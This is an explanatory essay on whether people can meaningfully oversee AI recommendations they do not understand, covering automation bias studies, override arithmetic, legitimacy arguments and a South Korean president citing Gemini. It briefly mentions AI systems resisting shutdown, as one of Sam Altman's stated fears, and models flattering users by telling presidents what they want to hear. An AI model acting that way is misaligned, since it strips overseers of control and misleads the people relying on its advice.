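# Human oversight of AI decisions that people do not understand

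## What it means to oversee a decision without understanding it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person watch what an AI system produces, with the power to question, change or stop it. Governments rely on it heavily. Judges, benefits caseworkers and military officers now work with decision aids, systems that give a score, warning or recommendation to the person who formally makes the decision. The usual protection against a bad recommendation is that this person must approve it first. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) notes that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in the United States, in the White House's policy framework and in new state legislation.

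Human approval of AI recommendations works only if the approver can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies also cause harm by giving agencies false confidence in flawed tools and letting agencies and vendors dodge responsibility when the tools fail.

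An agency often adopts an AI system because it expects the system to outperform its own experts at some task, and then asks those experts to catch the system's mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses this irony. The problem grows as the system improves. In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, imagined an extreme case in which a president can do no better than follow an AI's advice and cannot understand it. Whether such a president still oversees anything depends a good deal on what "understand" means.

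### Four things a person might understand

Someone who says they do not understand an AI system's recommendation could be missing any of the following:

- the mechanism, or how the system works inside;
- the reasons, or why it gave this output in this case;
- its reliability, or how often it is right on cases of this kind;
- the consequences, or what will follow from acting on the output and from ignoring it.

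A person can judge when to rely on a system without understanding how it works or why it made a particular recommendation. Consider a commuter whose navigation app recommends leaving the motorway one exit early. The commuter does not know how the routing software works or why it recommends the side road today. But after two years of driving this route with the app, the commuter knows that its detours usually save time and that a bad one adds ten minutes, which is enough for a sensible policy on when to follow it. An engineer who wrote the software might use it to drive through unfamiliar mountains in winter. The engineer knows the mechanism and could probably reconstruct the reasons for a route, but does not know whether the map data for the region are any good, or what happens to a car on that pass after snow. The commuter is better placed than the engineer to decide when to ignore the app.

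But the commuter knows the app's track record (how often its past recommendations proved right on comparable decisions) only from ordinary days. When a flood fills the underpass, that record is no help, and the commuter keeps the car out of the water because they can see it.

Officials are not the only people who don't know how current AI systems work or why they reach a particular decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the techniques for looking inside models require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Tests before release also often fail to predict how a system behaves in use, which makes its reliability hard to establish in advance. An agency can still learn how reliable a system is by recording how often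 it is right, provided that similar cases recur and the outcomes become known, as happens with commutes but not with decisions to go to war.

Officials can judge some of the consequences of a decision without the system's help. A judge, for example, knows what a needless month in jail does to a defendant. But when the system's output is a prediction, such as the chance that the defendant will reoffend, the official knows how bad each mistake would be and relies on the system to estimate how likely it is.

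### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably. The overseer must have causal power, meaning that they can take some action that changes the outcome. They must have epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. They need self-control, the ability to choose that action and carry it out. And they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

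Each condition can fail by itself. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer no causal power. A person who watches a fleet of self-driving cars through uneventful hours will lose self-control in the relevant sense, because nobody can keep their attention on so dull a task. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may have the power, knowledge and concentration the job requires, and use them to push down applicants the system ranked highly. Too little time can make more than one condition fail, since someone with only a few seconds to answer a warning may be unable to grasp the situation or, in extreme cases, to press the button.

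Of the four conditions, only epistemic access is about understanding, and it requires less than one might expect. The overseer should know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what interventions exist and what each would lead to. They may be unsure or ignorant about the rest, as long as they know enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. Most of what they need to know concerns reliability and consequences. Explanations of the mechanism or the reasons are one possible way to improve a person's access, but the conditions do not require them.

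Ignorance does weaken the other conditions, however. It affects causal power least, since a clerk who understands nothing can still refuse to sign, although refusing at random reduces no risk. It affects motive more. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after every override (a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation) may let a bad output stand because they lack a good explanation for overruling it. An official who cannot follow the system's reasoning will often be in that position.

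On the same account, Sterz and colleagues take moral responsibility to require causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an official who signs off on a decision without adequate epistemic access is not morally responsible for the outcome, even if the signature implies otherwise. People in this role seem to feel less responsible too. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash that followed, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, not whether they are responsible, but a person who feels detached from the result has less reason to examine the next recommendation closely.

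*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns the conditions into practical steps. To monitor a system, a person must have signs of trouble available, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill and an action that is feasible at that moment. Intervening therefore takes both understanding and control. The paper warns that a badly designed arrangement produces an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

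Their framework also divides oversight among several layers. A radiologist corrects one AI-generated report, a designer tracks the tool's accuracy across many tasks and eventually retrains it, and a compliance officer can order the retraining. This division matters a lot when people cannot assess individual outputs, because reliability shows up mainly in aggregate. A lone reviewer sees one case at a time and may never learn the outcome, while an office that collects thousands of outcomes can calculate a track record. Green goes further and proposes institutional oversight as the central mechanism. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human review works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the tool.

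On these accounts, oversight is meaningful if the overseer can recognize the system's errors often enough and has the authority, time and motive to act on them. Rubber-stamping is formal approval without independent scrutiny, though it can look identical to meaningful oversight from the outside.

### Automation bias

Giving people the relevant knowledge does not guarantee that they will use it. Automation bias is the habit of following an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

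The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier had already described both kinds of error in earlier work with colleagues. In 1999, with Mark Burdick, they published the first study to directly compare performance on cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and gauges. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges were always right, and told the students with the monitor that it was highly reliable but could fail. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a false instruction that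 the instruments plainly contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions; nearly a quarter obeyed all six. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for students who had only the instruments. Compared with those students, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong. An agency that looked only at total accuracy would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but would not see that its staff had become much worse at catching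 the aid's errors.

The aid announced 94% of events, and the students guessed about 81%, so they did not overrate it. Most of them still made errors by relying on the aid, even though the same screen had an infallible check. Students who made more errors also tended to believe that the aid improved their accuracy and had taken over responsibility for monitoring. These are correlations, so the students may have formed these beliefs after they began relying on the aid.

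Professional pilots did no better than the undergraduates in a related simulation that Aviation Today describes, which suggests that boredom among students earning course credit does not fully explain the result. A warning system falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. Afterwards the same pilots stated on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Adding a second person may not help either. Skitka repeated the student experiment with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs, varying the training and reminding half of them to verify. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, whatever the condition.

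Everyone in these experiments had gauges to check the aid against. An official with a recommendation from an opaque system usually has nothing comparable, and following bad advice is a commission error only when contrary evidence is available. If an aid is right 94% of the time and there is no better check, deference (adopting a recommendation because of its source, without judging its content) may be the most reasonable course. Automation bias and lack of understanding are therefore separate problems with separate remedies. Better training or more time might get a pilot to look at the gauges, but neither will give an official independent evidence to check a recommendation against.

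### Distrust after seeing an algorithm err

Oversight can also fail when people rely too little on an AI. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a statistical model that forecasts better. They give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch, arrives late and shrugs it off. If a GPS device had made the same mistake, many drivers would hesitate to use it again.

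In one of five studies of how people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using data such as test scores and work experience. Some first saw how the model performed on 15 students, some saw how they themselves performed, and others saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model was more accurate than participants in every study, and on a second task, about airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model outperform them.

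These participants saw the system's results alongside the actual outcomes and a person's own attempts. That is the record an overseer would most want without access to the system's mechanism or reasons, but the participants drew the wrong lesson from it. The record was short, and on the admissions task the model missed by more than 20 percentile points on average. Still, the finding weakens the case for measuring oversight by how often reviewers override the system. A reviewer who overrides often may be exercising judgment or may only be reacting to the last visible mistake, and no one can tell which from the override rate alone.

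Effort plausibly explains part of why Skitka's students followed an aid they knew to be faulty, while Dietvorst's participants dropped a model they had seen outperform a human. The students were busy with a joystick, and following the aid was the easy option. Dietvorst's participants made one unhurried choice, and neither option took more work than the other.

### Automation bias with current AI

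Work with newer tools fits that reading. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures when they also had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or any other demographic factor, with sceptics catching more mistakes than people who viewed AI favourably. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. The stakes were low and participants could find the right answer by looking at the table, so the results are better evidence of people's willingness to check than of their ability.

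Drawing on this experiment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Proposed remedies include greater personal accountability and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff still catch errors. Much of the thinking behind these remedies comes from older kinds of automation, and their usefulness depends heavily on the setting.

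Long-term effects have been studied least. Spatola reports that, in his own experiments, people who got used to systems giving direct answers later became worse at spotting even obvious errors. The Safety Report cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. A doctor may therefore become less able to catch the system's mistakes after a year of approving its findings. Some researchers fear that the same decline could weaken human oversight across whole sectors, though the Safety Report calls this highly speculative for now.

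## The president who cannot do better than follow the AI

On 22 July 2025 Altman took questions at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks. Rob Blackwell, of the financial company IntraFi, asked what kept him up at night about AI. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman named three "scary categories". In the first, an adversary gets superintelligence before anyone else and uses it to design a bioweapon or take down the power grid before others can defend against it. In the second, AI systems resist attempts to switch them off. In the third, without any malice, AI systems become so much a part of society, and so much smarter than people, that people have to rely on them without really understanding what they are doing, and society veers in a strange direction.

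Altman's present-day example was young people who say they cannot make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything and will do whatever it advises. He thought this bad and dangerous even if the advice is better than any human therapist's. His longer-term example was a president who "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation but can't really understand it either". He imagined handing control of OpenAI to the AI on the same grounds, and conceded that this "might be the right decision in any individual case". He worried that such decisions would together move a large part of society's decision-making to a system that keeps changing in ways people do not fully understand.

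The Guardian's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear* (2025) listed presidents following ChatGPT's recommendations as part of Altman's "sweeping vision" of the future. That is misleading, because Altman was answering a question about his fears and did not propose that presidents do this. Earlier in the same conversation, he called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors, then said he really did not want to entrust his medical fate to it without a human doctor in the loop. He did not say what the doctor would add, and the same question arises about a president who follows ChatGPT's recommendations.

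### The case for following the advice

Some philosophers hold that power should go to whoever will use it best. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) cites Richard Arneson for the view that competence alone can give someone the right to exercise power. David Estlund, another political philosopher, set out an argument of this type in order to oppose it. If some political outcomes are better than others, regardless of how people reach them, and some people are better than the rest at finding them, then a government is more likely to be legitimate if it gives those people the final say. Estlund called rule by such people epistocracy, and the argument works just as well with an AI system in their place.

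In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher worries about government by algorithm but also gives the case for it. In certain fields, statistical systems predict better than human experts. An algorithm can find connections among millions of financial records that an understaffed tax agency cannot, which would bring in money for public services. Danaher also reports an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automated selection could protect minorities from the implicit bias of police and border officials. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers might filter out much of the bias. On this account, a government that wants better outcomes would often be well advised to defer to the algorithm.

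Suppose an AI chooses the right response to a public emergency nine times in ten, and the president, unaided, seven times in ten. Over a hundred such decisions, a president who insists on personal judgement would make about twenty more mistakes than one who follows the AI. Other people would suffer the consequences, so the president would need a good reason not to follow the AI.

### Why approval might not be oversight

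Whether or not the president should follow the advice, there is a separate question of whether a president who does so is overseeing anything. The argument that they are not runs as follows:

1. To oversee advice, a person must be able to tell when it is wrong.
2. To tell when advice is wrong, a person must understand its basis.
3. The president does not understand the basis of the AI's advice.
4. So the president's approval of the advice is not oversight.

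Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, an overseer needs both the power to refuse recommendations and some ability to tell which ones to refuse. The president can always refuse, but that alone is not oversight, so it does not refute the opening premise.

The premise is ambiguous, though, because advice can be wrong about the facts or about what to aim for, and a president need not be cleverer than the AI to notice the second kind of error. A president may not know whether a blockade would force a hostile government to negotiate, but can still reject the plan because it works by starving a city, provided that the AI or somebody else has disclosed how it works.

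The claim that the president does not understand the advice also needs qualifying. Altman's president does not know how the AI reaches its advice or the reasons for it. But the claim that the president cannot do better than follow the AI is about reliability, and someone must have established it by comparing the AI's decisions with the alternatives. Otherwise, the president only believes that the AI is better, perhaps because its maker said so. The hypothetical therefore assumes that someone already knows how reliable the AI is, which is the hardest thing to find out in practice.

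### How a layperson can judge an expert

The weakest premise is that people must understand the basis of advice to tell whether it is wrong. Presidents have long relied on economists and intelligence analysts whose work they could not check. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can be justified in trusting one expert over another when the two disagree.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that such trust is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have their own reasons to think the expert's are good. The layperson's reasons can come from five sources: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, signs of bias, and track records. Some of these apply to an AI much better than others.

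Judging experts by how they argue works badly when the expert is an AI. A listener who cannot assess the individual points in a debate may still notice that one expert rebuts everything and the other has no answer, which is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman grants that quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of mastery, but a poor one, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject well. A language model replies quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, and an AI that argues better than every official in the room may well win arguments even when it is wrong.

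Agreement is worth less than it seems even among humans. Goldman makes the point with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. What matters is how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false. When two experts, X and Y, both believe H, that ratio is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not-H)].

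The left-hand factor is the evidence from X alone, and the right-hand factor is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand factor equals 1 and Y adds nothing.

Suppose a president thinks a sanctions plan is as likely to work as to fail, and consults advisers who each get such questions right 80% of the time. One adviser's endorsement should raise the president's confidence to 80%. A second should raise it to about 94% if the advisers' errors are independent, but leave it at 80% if the second adviser merely repeats the first. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, who are as reliable as the guru but whose agreement confirms nothing. Extra copies of one AI model are close to being such followers. A rival company's model provides better confirmation, but only to the extent that it would avoid the first model's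 mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may share many of them.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, since examiners certify candidates who have mastered what the examiners already accept. The equivalent for an AI is a good result in tests run by independent evaluators. This works as long as the evaluators can recognise a right answer. If the AI outperforms every human expert, they would often have to wait to see whether its answers turn out to be right, although a computer can check some kinds of answer, such as mathematical proofs.

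Signs of bias do matter for AI advisers as well as human ones. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI's maker may have interests of its own, such as winning government contracts or lighter regulation. Training a model partly on users' approval may also lead it to tell presidents what they like to hear. But the philosopher Alexander Guerrero suggests that people are often, if not mostly, advised by human experts whose interests may differ from their own.

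That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople can verify some of an expert's successes themselves, because a question that is beyond them today can become easy later. In 2001, almost nobody could work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, people can conclude that the predictor must have knowledge or methods that others lack, even without learning what the methods are. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see that it works again after the repair.

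In some ways it is easier to get a track record for an AI than for a person. Officials could have a model answer a thousand old forecasting questions in an afternoon, more than any economist would agree to answer. The questions would need to have been settled after the model's training ended, since its training data might otherwise contain the answers. Officials would also have to repeat the test for each new version, because ChatGPT-6's record would not show how accurate ChatGPT-7 is. A track record is harder to get for war and other rare decisions, because there are few cases to test and a president who orders a strike never sees what would have happened without it.

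So people can have good grounds for trusting advice they do not understand. But a track record mainly shows how often an adviser is wrong, and to oversee a particular recommendation, the president needs to know whether that one is likely to be wrong. Breaking the record down by subject makes it more useful. A president who learned that the system forecasts inflation well but misjudges foreign leaders could look harder at its advice on foreign leaders. Disagreement from an adviser with independent sources also helps. Goldman's layperson has two experts to compare, but Altman's president has one adviser and nobody of equal ability to argue with it.

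### The arithmetic of overriding

Simple arithmetic shows how good a president's judgement would have to be. Take decisions with only two options, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. The AI is right with probability p. The president overrides a share r of its recommendations, and the AI is wrong in a share q of those. Overriding an error gains a correct decision, and overriding a good recommendation loses one. The gains come to rq and the losses to r(1 − q), so the final accuracy is

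p + rq − r(1 − q) = p + r(2q − 1).

Overriding helps only if q is above one half, meaning the AI is wrong in most of the cases where the president overrides it. The formula does not include the president's overall quality of judgement or their confidence.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the president overrides 20% of its recommendations. If the president picks them at random, q is 0.1 because the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and accuracy falls to 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.74. To break even, the president must be right in half of the overrides, or ten out of every hundred decisions. The AI makes only ten errors in a hundred decisions, so the president would have to catch all of them to do as well as someone who always follows the AI.

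| What the president does, per 100 decisions | Errors corrected | Good advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides 20 at random | 2 | 18 | 74% |
| Overrides 15, catching 60% of errors and rejecting 10% of good advice | 6 | 9 | 87% |
| Overrides 20, catching every error | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Overrides 2, both of them errors | 2 | 0 | 92% |

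The president who catches 60% of the errors can tell good advice from bad, and is six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. This president still makes the results worse, because there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one. In general, if the AI is right with probability p, overriding it improves the results only if the president's chance of rejecting a wrong recommendation, divided by their chance of rejecting a right one, exceeds p/(1 − p). That threshold is 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. As the AI improves, the same level of human skill can therefore go from improving the results to making them worse.

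Most presidential decisions have more than two options, so a president who correctly rejects the AI's plan may still replace it with another bad one. But the formula counts every mistake equally. If wrongly launching a strike would be twenty times as bad as wrongly holding back, it makes sense to refuse a recommendation to strike whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in twenty-one, or about 5%. If the AI is wrong a tenth of the time, a president with no other information should therefore refuse every strike it recommends, which would lower accuracy but also reduce the expected harm.

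A well-designed system would presumably have weighed those consequences before recommending anything, in which case the president would be correcting for them a second time. Still, a president can reasonably disagree with an AI about how much worse one outcome is than another, and can state in advance how to weigh the outcomes instead of vetoing decisions afterwards. The president can also ask for a second analysis or delay a decision that can wait. Either step has fewer drawbacks than reversing the decision and may show which recommendations deserve a veto.

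### Chess and other human-machine teams

Altman illustrated his fear with chess. He said that after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human and a chess program together played far better than either alone, because the program could offer ten moves and the human could pick the best. After two or three months, he said, programs became so strong that the human "only made it worse".

The partnership lasted much longer than that. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The following year Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both consulted computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who had engines of their own. In the mid-2010s Danaher, drawing on the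 economist Tyler Cowen, reported that human-computer teams still played the best chess in the world. By his account, people were still adding something fifteen years or more after Deep Blue's win. It is harder to say when this ended, but engines have become far stronger since, and Altman is probably right about chess today.

The longer history is more informative than Altman's short one because it gives some idea of what the humans contributed. Danaher notes that the best teams were not those whose human members understood chess best. Top-ranked players could even be a handicap because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. In terms of the formula, grandmasters overrode too often for the number of errors they caught. The amateurs of 2005 were much weaker players than the grandmasters they beat, but Kasparov credited them with skill at directing their computers. Like the commuter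 with the navigation app, they seem to have known when to trust the machine.

Chess is also about the easiest setting in which to learn whether a human is helping an AI. A game ends within hours, the result is undisputed, and a team can play hundreds of games. If grandmasters misjudged their own usefulness under those conditions, a president with a handful of crises per term is unlikely to do better. A president would also have to judge whether the AI's goal is what the country wants, a question that doesn't arise in chess because the goal is fixed.

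Experiments on other tasks have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Adding the AI improved on humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, but adding humans made the results worse when the AI was better.

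Altman's president is making decisions with an AI that is better at them, and so is on the losing side of both comparisons. The results suggest that a president who consults a better decision-maker and then overrules it at will may lose part of the benefit. But the benchmark is demanding, and a combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than the human alone, so the results don't give a president a reason to ignore AI.

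The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and used much weaker AI systems than today's, so we can infer little about any particular current tool from the size of the average loss. The pattern may well still hold, since it follows from the arithmetic above, and as AI improves, human corrections do harm on more tasks. Later work, such as Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, does not suggest that people have become good at checking.

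### What the president owes citizens

If only accuracy mattered, the president should follow the AI, and the approval would be a harmless formality as long as the president never used the veto. Danaher and Lazar both argue that this arrangement would still wrong the people the president governs.

Danaher thinks a coercive decision is legitimate, meaning that a government may rightfully impose it, only if the procedure is fair and the results are good. Others hold that only one of these matters. A court that tortured witnesses would not become legitimate by reaching more accurate verdicts, and a respectful procedure that reliably led to disaster would not be legitimate either. A fair procedure must, among other things, allow the people subject to it to take part in it and understand it. Increasing reliance on opaque algorithms makes both harder, and so threatens legitimacy even when the decisions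 are good.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the system is meant to be efficient, but they cannot find anything unless an algorithm plots their route. This matters little in a warehouse, but a government that taxes, jails or conscripts people owes them more than an assurance that its system tends to produce good results. People must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind those results, though not every technical detail.

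Danaher thinks that having a human approve each decision does not solve the problem. If the system is opaque even to specialists, the reviewer cannot follow it either. If specialists can follow it, citizens have to take their word for it, and rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm. Danaher concedes that citizens already depend on experts, but regards this as a compromise to improve on where possible.

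Lazar argues that when some people govern others, they put those others' freedom at risk and stand above them in a hierarchy. Democracies make this acceptable by limiting what officials may do and by giving citizens the power to authorise and remove them. Neither safeguard works if citizens cannot find out what officials are doing. Lazar concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine whether officials are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. Officials therefore have a duty to explain their decisions, owed mainly to the political community as a whole. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* defends an individual right, and Lazar regards the two arguments as complementary.

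Lazar's demands are fairly modest. Officials must be able to explain any decision if asked, but they need not explain every one or describe a neural network's internal workings. An adequate explanation would cover the rules a system applies, the evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised what. A president could supply much of this without understanding ChatGPT-7's reasoning.

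The president would have more trouble meeting a further demand, that citizens know why those who act in their name act as they do. Lazar compares a person who takes every decision from a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A nation whose leaders cannot explain their decisions is in a similar position, even if it prospers. The comparison is a little unfair to a good AI, because its success would not be luck, and a president who knows its track record has a reason to follow it that the horoscope reader lacks. But that reason is the same for every decision. Citizens could learn from it why the president trusted the AI, but not why a particular tariff or war was right.

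Lazar considers the objection that people care more about accuracy than about explanations. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that this reasoning would also justify a wise dictator, and that three features of medicine make opacity tolerable. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Government by AI often lacks all three. But where an agency can test a system properly, and citizens have reason to trust its operator, much of Lazar's case against opaque AI no longer applies. A forecast of hospital admissions might meet these conditions, but they would be hard to meet for a decision to go to war.

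Another objection is that human leaders are opaque too, and often make up their stated reasons afterwards. Lazar thinks this view of human reasoning is too gloomy, but his main reply is that the required explanations do not depend on knowing what anyone was thinking. A minister can show the procedure the department followed, the evidence it had and the rationale it recorded. Agencies could meet the same demands when they use algorithms. If Lazar is right, the objection to Altman's president is partly about poor record-keeping, which a government could fix.

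Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, challenges Danaher more directly. Volkov argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the obligations that rulers owe them. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy would apply to them with less force. This argument may help defend a system that governs in its own right, but it does little to defend Altman's president, who still holds the office, signs the orders and certainly has those obligations.

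Voters might also choose the arrangement knowingly, by electing a candidate who promises to follow ChatGPT-7. This is a better reply, because Lazar grounds authority in democratic authorisation. But Lazar likens authorisation to consent, which counts for little when people do not know what they are consenting to, and which they must be able to withdraw. Voters could know the system's record and the limits on its use, and they could vote the president out. It is less clear whether they could reverse the decision to follow the system. After some years of deference, the government might no longer employ people able to do the work without it, and a new president would face the same choice with fewer alternatives. Altman's worry about the sum of many reasonable decisions therefore applies to consent too, since each act of deference could be sensible and still make the next one harder to refuse.

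## Presidents who have consulted chatbots

In October 2026 the public learned that two presidents had asked commercial chatbots questions. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, announced it himself on social media to win an argument. Donald Trump's session became public ten months after it took place, through an anonymous official who spoke to a magazine. Either president could have had the chatbot's answer checked, because government lawyers could have answered Lee's question and intelligence analysts could have answered Trump's. Neither was in the position Altman imagined, of being unable to do better than the AI.

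### "I asked Gemini"

On 20 October, Kim Ji-yong, the first chief of South Korea's new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, sat in on a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee. Heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from such meetings. Opposition politicians objected that the agency might have to investigate the president, the ruling party or government officials, and that attending Cabinet would compromise its independence. The next day Lee replied on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini", which contained answers from Google's AI model.

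*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, in The Korea Times, reports Gemini's answer that the Government Organization Act puts both agencies under the president's authority, so keeping their chiefs out of Cabinet meetings would contradict the law. The South Korean daily Segye Ilbo quotes more of the answer, which is polemical in tone and describes the critics' position as unconstitutional sophistry that would leave the agencies in a sanctuary beyond democratic control.

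Opposition politicians then asked Gemini questions of their own. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party, the main opposition, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and received a warning that it could make their independence appear compromised. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that regular attendance was inappropriate, according to Gemini. The party's leader asked about President Lee's corruption trials, on hold since he took office, and reported the answer that of course they should resume. Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from a smaller party, asked why the country did not just replace the president with Gemini.

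According to OhmyNews, Lee answered on Thursday that he had cited Gemini to show his critics how badly their argument failed on elementary logic and facts, not because he didn't know the answer. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said the claim that Lee relied on AI to govern distorted the facts. Lee "only checked facts on laws with the AI", Sung told reporters, and the decision about attendance expressed the president's own philosophy.

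The order of events supports Sung on the main point. Lee had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, and Kim had already sat in Cabinet by the time Lee posted. There is no sign that Gemini had any part in the decision. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that before taking office Lee spoke of relying on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. That remark was about research and does not show that he lets a chatbot make decisions.

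The claim that Lee was only checking facts is weaker. He said he already knew the answer, and if so, he was using Gemini to persuade. The answer also went well beyond the text of the law. Under the Act, as summarized by Segye Ilbo, the president directs all central agencies, and heads of important agencies named by the prime minister may attend Cabinet and speak about their work. This lets the chiefs attend but does not obviously forbid leaving them out, and earlier governments had left out heads of investigative bodies. Gemini's answer combined a fact anyone can look up with a constitutional argument lawyers could dispute, and stated both with equal confidence. A reader can tell the two apart by reading the statute, without knowing how Gemini works.

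### One model, rival answers

The two sides' answers are compatible. Lee's was mostly about the law, while Kim Jae-won's was about how the arrangement might look. An investigator's presence in Cabinet can be lawful and still damage public confidence. Na Kyung-won, another People Power Party lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", but the charge applies about equally to Kim's question.

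An answer that Gemini would give whether or not it was true confirms nothing, like the agreement of Goldman's slavish followers. If asked whether a meeting between a president and an investigator could create a perception of bias, Gemini will nearly always say yes, even if the meeting is harmless. It will also write a rebuttal of someone's critics on request, even if the critics are right. The Korea Times and Segye Ilbo quote the answer Lee received but not the question he typed, so it is hard to judge how much weight the answer deserves. Its combative tone suggests that he asked for a rebuttal, or that Gemini inferred his view from the way he asked.

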